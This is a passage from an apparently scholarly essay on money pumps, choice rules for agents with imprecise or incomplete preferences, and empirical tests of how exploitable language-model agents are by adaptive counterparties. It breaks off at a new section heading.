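If the agent refuses B, it ends with A against the first counterparty, when it could have had A+. If it accepts B, it ends with B against the second, when it could have had B+. It can't tell which counterparty it faces when it has to answer. Tossing a coin doesn't help much, because at least one of the counterparties will still make it miss a gain at least half the time.

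Agents with complete preferences face the same problem. An agent that cares only about v₁ would refuse B, and the first counterparty would leave it with 10 when it could have had 11. A counterparty that knows the agent's rule can arrange this at no cost by attaching the gain to the answer the agent won't give. It also earns nothing from this, so a hostile counterparty is more likely to target the first two guarantees.

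### Four hundred offers

A permissive agent may refuse either trade in the Single-Souring pump (A for B, then B for A-), so Gustafsson calls non-forcing pumps "implausible as exploitation schemes".

This is a fair description of a single attempt, but suppose the counterparty repeats every refused offer and the agent tosses a coin each time it faces a gap. Each acceptance then takes two offers on average, so a lap of two trades takes an average of four. The agent loses one unit on each valuation per lap. After 400 offers, it has completed about 100 laps and lost about 100 units by every valuation. The loss falls between roughly 90 and 110 units about 95 per cent of the time.

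A counterparty that knows the valuations can take more from the agent. Each trade moves the agent 6 units down on one valuation and 6 up on the other, so the counterparty can make every trade almost 6 units worse and still leave the agent slightly better off on one valuation. Over the 200 or so trades that the agent accepts, it could then lose almost 1,200 units.

The counterparty risks very little. Whenever the agent stops accepting, the counterparty has at worst given up B for A once, and it keeps all the fees it has collected. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, similarly defines exploitation as gains that grow without limit for a trader whose possible losses stay limited. In its example, a market keeps pricing a share in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share each day. The trader only spends money until someone proves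 the claim, and then gains 50 cents a day for as long as the market keeps its price.

If the agent accepts a trade across a gap with probability p, it loses about 200p units over 400 offers, or 20 units if p is one in ten and 2 units if p is one in a hundred. So Gustafsson's remark holds if the agent almost always refuses such trades or the counterparty gets only a few chances. It also holds if the agent settles every gap in favour of the same valuation, because it would then never complete a lap. An agent with the look-back rule can accept B, but will then refuse A- however many times the counterparty offers it.

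### Steering the agent towards one valuation

The look-back rule gives only the first guarantee. Suppose the agent holds something worth (10, 10), and the counterparty offers an option worth (−90, 10.1). The agent has no strict preference between the two, so the rule permits the trade. The trade isn't a sure loss, because the agent gains 0.1 according to v₂, but it loses 100 according to v₁.

The counterparty can then offer (−190, 10.2), (−290, 10.3), and so on. The rule permits each step because v₂ ranks each new option above everything in the record. After ten steps the agent holds an option worth (−990, 11). An agent with more valuations is even more exposed, since each new option has to rank highest on only one of them.

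A counterparty can easily construct trades this lopsided when an agent's probabilities are imprecise. For example, suppose an agent puts the probability of some claim H between 10 and 80 per cent, and is offered a bet that wins $28.70 if H is true and loses $114.30 if it is false. The bet's expected value is 10 cents at a probability of 80 per cent and −$100 at 10 per cent. The look-back rule lets the agent accept, and the counterparty can then offer the same bet again for larger stakes.

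The status-quo rule forbids every one of these trades, because each would leave the agent worse off on at least one valuation. The rule's usual drawback is that it misses sure gains, as when it keeps the agent from trading A for B on the way to A+. The agent can miss out on a lot this way when counterparties aren't trying to exploit it. But a hostile counterparty has little reason to offer A+ for B once the agent has traded A for B, so the agent loses less by refusing the first trade. If both sides would gain from the pair of trades, the counterparty can offer A+ for A directly, which the status-quo rule allows.

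As a compromise, the agent can follow the look-back rule but set a floor under each valuation, say 7 units below the starting holding's score, and refuse anything that falls below either floor. An agent that starts with A may then still accept B or M = (6, 6), but can never end up more than 7 units worse off by either valuation. The floors need no common scale, because the agent can set each one in the units of the valuation it applies to.

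The floors don't interfere with the protection against sure loss either. The proof of that protection requires the agent to accept strict improvements unless the record forbids them, and any improvement on a holding above the floors is also above them. But the agent must keep the floors where they were at the start. If it reset them after each trade, the counterparty could make it lose 7 units at a time.

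### Promises that the counterparty can withdraw

Plan rules do well in a known tree because the agent can see where a series of trades leads. In this game, the agent knows only what the counterparty tells it about later trades. Suppose the agent holds A, and the counterparty promises to give it A+ if it first accepts A- = (9, 3). The best plan appears to end with A+, so an agent that follows a plan rule accepts A-. The counterparty then leaves, and the agent is left with A-, a sure loss.

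An agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake. If it cares only about v₁, it gives up 10 for 9 because it expects 11. Gustafsson requires the agent in a money pump to know the whole series of offers, which rules out cases like this as evidence of irrationality. He also mentions the philosopher R. A. Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. A case involving a false promise meets neither condition, but the agent still loses a unit on each valuation.

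It could protect itself by treating the promise as a gamble. If q is the probability that the counterparty will keep its word, accepting A- has expected scores of

(9 + 2q, 3 + 2q),

and beats A by both valuations only if q is above one half. More generally, an agent that gives up s units for a promised gain of g units needs q to exceed s/(s + g). For a promised gain of 99 units, one chance in a hundred is enough to break even. A counterparty that intends to break its promise can make it as large as it likes, so the agent should trust large promises less. A record of kept promises is weak evidence too, because the counterparty may keep nine small ones in order to break a large one.

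It is safer to combine the plan rule with the look-back rule. The agent plans with the promised offers in mind, but takes only steps that the look-back rule would allow even if no further offer came. It may accept B on the way to a promised A+, since being left with B is not a sure loss. It must refuse A-, and it must not turn down A+ today to wait for an A++ promised for tomorrow. This agent can't pay in advance for anything unless a third party holds the money or a contract binds the seller, so that payment and delivery become a single trade.

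### What an offer reveals

An agent can lose on a trade that looks good on every valuation if it ignores the counterparty's reason for offering the trade. Suppose again that the agent puts the probability of H between 10 and 80 per cent, and a counterparty offers it a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if H is true. On that range the ticket seems to be worth at least $10, but a counterparty that knows whether H is true will sell at $5 only if H is false, so an agent that relies on its original range loses $5 every time it buys.

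The agent should update on the offer. Let k be the probability that the counterparty knows the answer, and suppose that an uninformed counterparty would make the offer either way. If the agent's probability for H was p, then after the offer it is

p(1 − k) / (1 − pk).

If k is 60 per cent, the range of 10 to 80 per cent becomes roughly 4 to 62 per cent. The ticket is then worth as little as $4.26, so a status-quo agent refuses it. An agent with a single probability of 45 per cent would value the ticket at about $25 and buy it, and would keep buying until k reached about 94 per cent. The status-quo agent is more cautious because it buys only if even its least favourable probability supports the purchase.

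Several theorems in economics show that people who reason this way won't trade on information alone. *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade* (Lubensky and Smith, 2014) lists versions by Robert Aumann, by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, and by Jean Tirole. So an informed party trades only with someone who has another reason to trade, such as a greater need for money, or who fails to draw the right inference from the offer.

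Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, study an outsider trading with an informed party, whose belief will depend on what it learns. They show that the outsider is safe from trades that the informed party would welcome whatever it learned if and only if the outsider's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs the informed party might end up with.

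One of their examples has three states. The informed party learns whether state 3 obtains. If it doesn't, the informed party gives state 1 a probability of 90 per cent and state 2 a probability of 10 per cent. The outsider gives the three states probabilities of 10, 0 and 90 per cent. The two consider a trade in which the outsider receives 1 from the informed party in state 1 and pays it 9 in state 2, while nothing changes hands in state 3. The outsider expects to gain 0.1, and the informed party expects to break even whatever it learns, so a small side payment from the outsider makes both eager to trade. The outsider's mistake is to rule out state 2 when the informed party does not.

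Hellman and Pintér consider only outsiders with a single probability function. An outsider with a set of functions can meet their condition more easily if it follows the status-quo rule. If at least one function in the set is an average of the right kind, any such trade has an expected value of zero or less under that function, and the agent will refuse it. A permissive agent needs every function in its set to meet the condition, since it can accept a trade that has a positive expected value under any one of them.

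These results assume that both sides can work out what an offer implies. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) studies trade between AI agents that share the same prior beliefs but have limited computing power. If one has slightly more power than the other, they settle into a stable state without trade. If their power is exactly equal, some games have no stable outcome, and the agents keep changing their strategies.

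### New descriptions of old options

An agent that follows the look-back rule may not recognise an old option under a new description, just as the musician may not recognise the old law job under a new title. A counterparty that designs its offers can try different descriptions until one misleads the agent. If each description independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300.

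The agent can leave a margin for error by lowering both scores of any option that might be an old one in disguise. Suppose the musician wrongly scores the retitled job at (9, 5). Taking 2 units off each score gives (7, 3), and the look-back rule then forbids the job because the old one was worth (10, 4). With a larger margin, the agent avoids more disguised options but also rules out more harmless trades.

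Agents that bet are vulnerable in the same way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents' probabilities are coherent, describes how an agent takes a sure loss if it assigns different probabilities to two descriptions of one event. The same happens if the agent gives a narrow event a higher probability than a wider one that contains it. If an agent pays $50 for a ticket on rain with thunder and sells a ticket on rain for $40, it loses at least $10 whatever the weather. The counterparty can make any such loss as large as it likes by raising the stakes.

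A range of probabilities gives the agent some protection here. If its probabilities were exact, any difference between those it gave to two descriptions of the same event would be enough for a sure loss. A status-quo agent with ranges can't take a sure loss on the pair if the ranges overlap, because some single probability then fits both descriptions. But suppose it puts the chance of "rain" between 30 and 50 per cent, and the chance of "wet weather", described so as to mean the same thing, between 55 and 70. A counterparty can sell it a $100 ticket on wet weather for $54, buy a $100 ticket on rain from it for $51, and make a certain $3.

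How much wording affects real systems is an empirical question. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers influence AI shoppers, cites an experiment in which product order and textual nudges caused large, predictable shifts in the choices of several language-model agents.

### Signals that widen the agent's probabilities

The counterparty can also choose what the agent learns, and so cause dilation on purpose. Economists study this tactic under the name "ambiguous persuasion".

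*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng 2020) describes a politician who wants a voter to support the existing policy over a new one. The new policy is better in one of two equally likely states and worse in the other. Suppose the existing policy is worth 0 in both states, and the new one is worth 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. Without further information, the voter chooses the new policy, which is worth 0.5 on average.

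The politician can commit to a study of the new policy. If the state is good, the best ordinary study reveals this half the time. Otherwise it gives no clear result. After an unclear result, which occurs three quarters of the time, the bad state has a probability of two thirds. The policies are then equally good, so the voter may side with the politician.

An ambiguous study does better. It reports "red" in one state and "blue" in the other, but nobody knows which colour stands for which state. If the voter updates under each possible meaning of the colours, either report leaves the probability of the bad state anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. A voter who goes by the worst case then always supports the existing policy, even though both reports are useless. Before seeing a report, the same voter would have judged always choosing the new policy to be better than always keeping the existing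 one.

This tactic fails if the voter makes a plan before hearing the report and keeps to it. Cheng proves that when both sides judge by worst cases and the receiver keeps to the plan that seemed best at the start, the sender gains nothing by using an ambiguous study instead of an ordinary one. The receiver's plan must be a best response to at least one of the ordinary studies that the ambiguous one might turn out to be, so the sender could have committed to that study and done at least as well by its own worst-case standard.

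A sender who worries less about worst cases than the receiver can still profit in some games, though not in the voter's game. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) examines when senders gain if both sides have less extreme attitudes to ambiguity. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, extends the protection to agents whose probabilities are imprecise from the start, but proves it only for two states and two actions. With more, the original proof fails because the receiver's worst case can mix several priors.

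The status-quo rule doesn't help against this tactic if the existing policy counts as the agent's holding. As with the pair of tickets on heads and tails, the agent would have traded before the news but has a preference gap afterwards, so it keeps the existing policy. It avoids a sure loss but passes up an alternative that was better by every valuation at the start.

### Competition between counterparties

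So far the agent has faced one counterparty at a time. If several compete, one might expect them to undercut each other's fees until the pump extracts nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a result of this kind in *Safety in Markets*. They consider consumers whose preferences change over time and who may mispredict their own later behavior. In a competitive equilibrium, none of these consumers makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

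Laibson (2018) gives an example in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. A consumer has 3 units of some good to use on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. On day 1 the consumer's utility is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts used each day. This utility weighs days 2 and 3 equally, and the consumer expects to go on doing so. But when day 2 arrives, utility becomes ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, and day 3 counts for only half as much as day 2.

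| | Monopolist | Competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The monopolist first offers to even out consumption between days 2 and 3, and takes as much in return as the consumer will give up. The next day it offers to shift consumption back to day 2, and again takes as much as it can. The consumer accepts both offers and ends up with less on every day, losing about a third of a unit in total. In the competitive market, rival traders exchange a unit on one day for a unit on another, so the consumer changes plans in the same two ways but returns to the starting point without loss. A consumer who correctly foresaw the change in preferences would avoid the loss even when dealing with the monopolist.

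According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015), the theorem assumes that consumers know current and future prices, which stay fixed, and that each day's consumption contributes separately to utility. Laibson and Yariv found that without the second assumption, a consumer can end up with goods worth less at market prices than the original ones. Selden and Wei prove that the protection also holds under a different condition, which ensures that a single unchanging utility function can explain the consumer's choices. In an earlier version of the theorem, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, consumers with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour may still be open to exploitation. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that an economy with such changing preferences may have no competitive equilibrium, in which case the theorem does not apply.

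Laibson and Yariv's consumers can rank all their options at any moment, so the theorem doesn't directly cover agents with preferential gaps. But competition can protect those agents for a simpler reason. Suppose an agent has swapped A for B, and one trader offers A- for B. A rival who has A can offer it for B and still gain from the trade. The permissive rule forbids choosing A- when A is on the same menu, so the agent may switch between A and B without ending up worse off. This works only if the agent sees both offers before it answers. If it accepts A- first, no rival has a reason to trade A for A-.

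Competition doesn't prevent every loss. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days and trades at competitive prices to 3, 2 and 1. The theorem allows this because the consumer doesn't end up with less on every day. Yet on each of the three days, the consumer prefers the starting point to the result. If we treat the three days' preferences as a set of valuations, the consumer has taken a sure loss in a perfectly competitive market.

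Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, show that a market can itself be used to exploit agents. Their agents decide whether to buy a lottery by observing one person who has already bought it, and they buy if that person did well. They can be exploited through speculative trade, over time, in an asset with no intrinsic value. Unlike Laibson and Yariv's agents, who mispredict their own future preferences, these agents misjudge what they are buying.

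Gustafsson also doubts the suggestion that free entry would bring down the price of being pumped. He writes that competition would lower each exploiter's profit, but "the exploitees would still lose their money". This is right if exploiters take turns, each collecting a smaller share of the same total, but not if they bid against each other for the same trade, as in Laibson's example, because then the consumer keeps the difference. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) reaches an intermediate conclusion. In its model of firms and naive consumers, competition eliminates profits and can reduce exploitation, but does not correct the bad choices consumers make because of their misperceptions.

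Rivals may not gain by warning the victim. Suppose an account costs a bank $50 to provide, and half of the bank's customers pay $90 in extra fees that they failed to foresee. The fees average $45 per customer, so competition drives the price of the account down to $5. A rival without hidden fees must charge $50. If it teaches a customer to avoid the first bank's fees, and avoiding them takes $10 worth of effort, the customer does better to stay with the first bank, for a total of $15. Laibson calls this "the curse of education".

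### One agent, one AI counterparty

An AI counterparty that deals privately with one agent is closer to Laibson's monopolist than to his competitive market. Laibson models the exploitation as a game in which a monopolist makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer each day, and private bargaining can easily take that form. The theorem's requirement of known, fixed prices fails if the seller can set a new price for each agent in each round. Software can also make 400 offers, or try 300 descriptions, at almost no cost, while a human trader might reasonably give up after the first few refusals. Sellers can also be trained to bargain. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that a small model trained this way captured more of the gains from trade than much larger general-purpose models.

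An AI buyer also has an advantage, because it can easily collect offers from many sellers before it accepts one. Whether this restores competition depends on the sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that pricing agents built on language models can keep prices high even when they sell identical goods and the cheapest seller wins every customer. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, find that markets of such agents approach equilibrium more slowly than human markets, or not at all. So an agent that deals with AI sellers should not rely on the market to protect it, and needs a rule that works against a single counterparty.

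The table compares the rules. Each cell gives the answer first for a known tree, then for offers that the counterparty adapts to the agent. The answers assume that the agent can always keep what it holds, recognizes old options and has settled valuations, and that no option involves chance.

| Rule | No sure loss | No loss by any valuation | No missed sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive rule, one trade at a time | no / no | no / no | no / no |
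| Status-quo rule | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
| Look-back rule | yes / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Look-back rule with floors | yes / yes | limited loss / limited loss | no / no |
| Plan rule that trusts promises | yes / no | no / no | yes / no |
| Plan rule with look-back check | yes / yes | no / no | partly / no |
| Single valuation, accepts only improvements | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
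| Single valuation, plans and trusts promises | yes / no | yes / no | yes / no |

The plan rule with a look-back check gets only "partly" in a known tree because it passes up gains that require a temporary sacrifice, such as going through A- to reach A+. Against adaptive offers, an agent that has a single valuation and accepts only improvements has the same three answers as a status-quo agent with a set of valuations. The single-valuation agent will make more trades, since it has only one valuation to satisfy, but completing its preferences gives it no additional guarantee.

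## Measured exploitability of AI agents

A choice rule protects an agent only if the agent applies it every time. Most AI agents run on language models, and developers do not normally give these models an explicit set of valuations or a rule for choosing between options that the valuations leave unranked. Researchers therefore have to test how the models choose and how much a counterparty could gain from them.

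An agent's answers are incoherent if no single valuation fits them all, as when it puts different prices on two descriptions of the same ticket. Its preferences are imprecise if it consistently leaves some options unranked against each other, such as A = (10, 4) and B = (4, 10). A trader can profit from incoherent prices as soon as the agent trades at them, whereas an agent with imprecise preferences loses only if it chooses carelessly between unranked options. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that has to choose between unranked options can also give answers that no single valuation fits.

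### The largest guaranteed profit against a forecast

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate how much a trader could win for certain by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's forecasts. Like de Finetti, they treat each stated probability as a price at which the model would both buy and sell bets on the event.

Suppose the model states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n events. List every outcome that the events distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrageur chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it. The largest guaranteed profit is

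max over b of minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The minimum is the arbitrageur's result in the worst outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of spreading the stakes. Without the limit on total stakes, the arbitrageur could make any guaranteed profit as large as they liked. The problem is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly.

In one example, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. An arbitrageur can therefore buy a $100 ticket on each narrow range and sell one on the wide range.

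| Bet | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy "−1 to 0" for $40.00 | +60.00 | −40.00 | −40.00 |
| buy "0 to 1" for $38.33 | −38.33 | +61.67 | −38.33 |
| sell "−1 to 1" for $81.67 | −18.33 | −18.33 | +81.67 |
| total | +3.34 | +3.34 | +3.34 |

The profit is $3.34 on tickets with a total face value of $300, or about 1.1 per cent.

Andrews and Sarkar show that this figure also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. It is the smallest margin within which the probabilities can each be adjusted to make them coherent. Here, raising 0.4000 and 0.3833 by 0.0111 each and lowering 0.8167 by the same amount is just enough.

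An agent can therefore prevent others from exploiting its incoherence by keeping a gap between its buying and selling prices. Suppose the model bought each ticket only at $1.12 or more below its forecast and sold only at $1.12 or more above it. The arbitrageur would then pay at least $80.57 for the two narrow tickets and get at most $80.55 for the wide one. The forecasts would still be incoherent, but nobody could use them to make a certain profit.

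### What makes the forecasts less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. For each combination, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the stock, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent. The guaranteed profit against it averaged 0.2 per cent of the total stake and reached at least 1 per cent for 6 of the 100 combinations. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 per cent. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, the profit averaged about 20 per cent. On a $100 ticket, these profits correspond to an average margin of about 21 cents on either side of the forecast for GPT-OSS-120B and $20 for Mistral Small.

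The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence does not guarantee good forecasts. A model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent, yet any informed counterparty could win money from it by betting against it.

Logical links between questions increased the arbitrageur's profit. When Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks together, adding questions about joint events to the questions about each stock raised the average profit by 0.24 per cent of the stake. Some increase was expected, because extra questions can only give the arbitrageur more ways to bet, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. In a linked set, some of the joint events add up exactly to one of the single events, so their probabilities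 must too. A dispersed set has no such sums. The profit was higher for linked sets than for dispersed sets, by 0.10 per cent of the stake for two stocks and by 0.21 per cent for two days.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, saying, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and some increased incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and one expressing optimism. Naming the company also increased incoherence, and adding a news headline about the company increased it further.

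Random variation explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95 per cent of the time, so averaging its answers helped only slightly. Asking about all 14 events in one session removed almost all the incoherence.

A counterparty that asks for each price in a new conversation and chooses what else to mention would therefore get this model's least coherent prices. Pricing all the related events together before quoting any of them could prevent this. The evidence comes from forecasts of stock returns, and the experiments on wording used only one model. The profits are also hypothetical, since nobody could trade with the models at these prices.

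### Buying prices above selling prices

If an agent's valuations of an object are imprecise, the most it will pay for the object should be no higher than the least it will accept for it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked small open-weight models for the highest price they would pay for items such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella, and the lowest price at which they would sell them. In every model they tested, the average selling price was below the average buying price, whereas people usually ask more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it.

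A trader could sell these items to such a model and buy them back for less. If the model honoured its stated prices, it would certainly lose money, and the loss could be explained without any gap in its preferences.

Tak and colleagues also had the models choose between a bet on drawing red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and the same bet on an urn whose mixture was unspecified. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time. A gamma-maximin agent with a wide range of probabilities would do the same, but so would an agent that expected the unspecified urn to hold mostly black balls, so these choices don't establish that the models have imprecise probabilities. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would also have to offer bets on black. One model that appeared neutral between the urns was following the order in which the options were listed.

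### What the tests mean by completeness

Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four axioms of expected utility theory and found that models that reason before answering satisfy them more often than models that don't. To test completeness, they asked the same question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. A model passed if it chose the same option both times, and failed if its choice changed with the order or if it said the options were incomparable.

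This mostly tests whether the order of the options affects the answer. A model with a stable gap could pass if it habitually settled that gap the same way, and a model with no gap could fail if it tended to choose the first option. The instructions allowed only "A", "B" or "Indifferent" as answers, so models had no permitted way to report a gap.

Even the answer "Indifferent" is hard to interpret. In one reasoning transcript that Tak and colleagues print, a model compares receiving $20 with receiving $30 and considers answering "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money. It concludes that it should give that answer, but then answers that it prefers the $30.

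Tak and colleagues' continuity test would also penalize some preference gaps. It varies the chance of the better prize in a lottery from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, and the model should switch only once between the lottery and a sure amount. Aumann's cocoa drinker might switch back and forth at probabilities within the gap, and so score lower. But in the versions they gave the models, Tak and colleagues included instructions to maximize money, which should leave no gap.

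Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use "completeness" in yet another sense. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. A model's completeness score is the probability that it answers with one of the offered labels, such as "A" or "B", rather than some other word, so a model that picked a label at random whenever it had a preferential gap would still get a perfect score.

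Buchanan and Foster also found that the models almost always rejected portfolios with a lower return and a higher risk, and that their rankings were at or near perfect transitivity. The models did worse when irrelevant features changed. Moving a portfolio to another position in the menu could alter the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third portfolio could alter how strongly the model favoured one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the options are close. A counterparty looking for trades that cross a gap, or for nearly equal options, would be offering the model close options of this kind.

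### Transitivity in moral choices

Models rank portfolios more consistently than they rank moral wrongs. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. They switched off reasoning and read each model's choice probabilities directly from the first word or symbol of its answer.

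| Requirement | Sets that met it | GPT-5.2, the best performer |
|---|---|---|
| one ranking fits every choice at a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| one ranking fits every choice at a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
| a random mixture of rankings fits the choices | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. These problems disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then seemed to have a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking did not match the choices in any individual set.

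Incoherence could explain the failures, but so could gaps in the agent's preferences, since it has to answer "1" or "2" even where it has a gap. If it settles gaps by choosing whichever wrong is listed first, reversing the order will reverse its answers.

One would expect a mixture of rankings from an agent that has several valuations and acts on a randomly chosen one each time. Since 47 of the 60 sets do not fit any such mixture, the models were mostly not choosing in that way. They could still have preference gaps and settle them by some other method.

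### How a souring test would find a gap

A single forced choice between A and B shows which option the agent took, but not why. Even a hundred repetitions may show only that it takes each about half the time. To tell whether the agent has a preference, a tie or a gap, a tester can sour one option (make it slightly worse), repeat the choice, and check that the agent still prefers the original to the soured version. The table shows how often an agent would take the option listed first in each row if it settled both gaps and ties by tossing a coin.

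| Choice | Gap | Indifference | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| A- or B | half the time | never | half the time |
| A or B- | half the time | always | half the time |
| A or A- | always | always | half the time |

The last row matters because, in every other row, a model that hasn't understood the options or ignores them looks like an agent with a gap.

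Noise makes the test harder because an agent with a single valuation may misjudge options slightly, so that a small souring shifts its choices by only a few percentage points. The researcher should therefore sour A by different amounts and record how often the agent takes it. A plateau followed by a drop is evidence of a gap, while a steady decline suggests noise. In the example, the gap between A and B persists until A has lost 6 on both scores, so an agent that tosses a coin would take the soured A half the time after a loss of 5 and never after a loss of 8. If a noisy agent takes it 45 per cent of the time after a loss of 1 and its errors follow the usual logistic curve, that rate would fall to 27 per cent after a loss of 5 and 17 per cent after a loss of 8.

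In this test, a steady decline in how often the agent chooses A does not prove that the agent has no gap. An agent that has many valuations and acts on a random one each time will also change its choices gradually, because each additional souring makes A the worse option on a few more of its valuations.

Researchers would also need to swap the order of the options, reword them and repeat the test in new sessions, since a gap that depends on the wording is not stable. Buchanan and Foster's test of continuity may already have produced some suitable data. They compared a fixed portfolio with one that changes step by step from worse to better, and calculated the odds of choosing each at every step. Their score records only whether the odds pass through even, but a long stretch of nearly even odds between two steep sections would suggest a gap.

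### The money pump index

Economists have a measure of how much an arbitrageur could extract from a person's inconsistent purchases. Echenique and colleagues introduced it in 2011 as the money pump index, and Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains it with an example that can be put in terms of weekly shopping. In week 1 a shopper spends $11 on a basket when the basket from week 2 would have cost $8. In week 2 the shopper spends $9 when the basket from week 1 would have cost $7. On the usual interpretation, the shopper thought the week 1 basket worth at least $3 more in the first week, and the week 2 basket worth at least $2 more in the second. An arbitrageur who sold the shopper both upgrades would make $5. The index divides this by the shopper's total spending:

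(3 + 2) / (11 + 9) = 25 per cent.

With a third week of purchases, Kader's example contains two more cycles, worth 12.5 and 20 per cent, and the average over all three is about 19 per cent. The number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of purchases, and 25 purchases allow more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader therefore estimates the average from random samples of cycles. He applies the method to supermarket data from human shoppers.

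In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests testing language models by giving them budgets and prices and checking whether their purchases fit a single utility function. Andrews mentions money pump indices as one possible score, but notes that they can jump when the model's purchases change only slightly. In a 2023 study Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 on a related index, on which 1 means no detectable inconsistency. That study used only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets. Other work Andrews cites found that giving a model a specialist role, such as "biotechnology expert", made its purchases substantially less consistent.

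The index measures what a trader could extract from someone who would repeat each choice on demand, so it overstates the danger to a careful agent with incomplete preferences. It assumes that each purchase expresses a preference, which Bewley rejects. A shopper who can't rank the two baskets could score 25 per cent and still lose nothing to the arbitrageur, provided they follow the status-quo rule once they have a basket and so refuse to pay for the upgrades.

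### Agents that trade for people

An AI agent that trades for a person can also lose by misjudging what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees from six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes, and an agent running on Claude then haggled with the other agents for a book the employee would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with their agents'.

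On average, the agents agreed with their owners on 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. If an agent swapped a random book for another that it ranked higher, its owner would still be worse off about 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

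An agent in this position has good reason to hold imprecise preferences on its owner's behalf. It could treat every ranking that fits the conversation as a valuation and follow the status-quo rule. It would then make fewer trades that its owner regretted but, as usual, miss some gains. Asking the owner a few more questions might reduce both errors.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal*, also suggested that the choice of model matters. Agents bought and sold employees' belongings in four parallel markets, two using only the model Opus and two using a mixture of Opus and the smaller Haiku. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees*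 (2026), the 69 employees made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Employees represented by more advanced models got better results, and those who did worse did not seem to notice.

An agent can miss a better deal without being money-pumped. Suppose an agent pays $25 for a lamp that is worth $30 to the agent's owner, when a tougher negotiator would have paid $15. The owner still gains $5, but the agent missed a larger gain by accepting too early. No choice rule can prevent this against an unknown counterparty. Neither experiment was designed to test whether an agent would trade its way back to a worse version of what it started with.

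### An experiment with an adaptive counterparty

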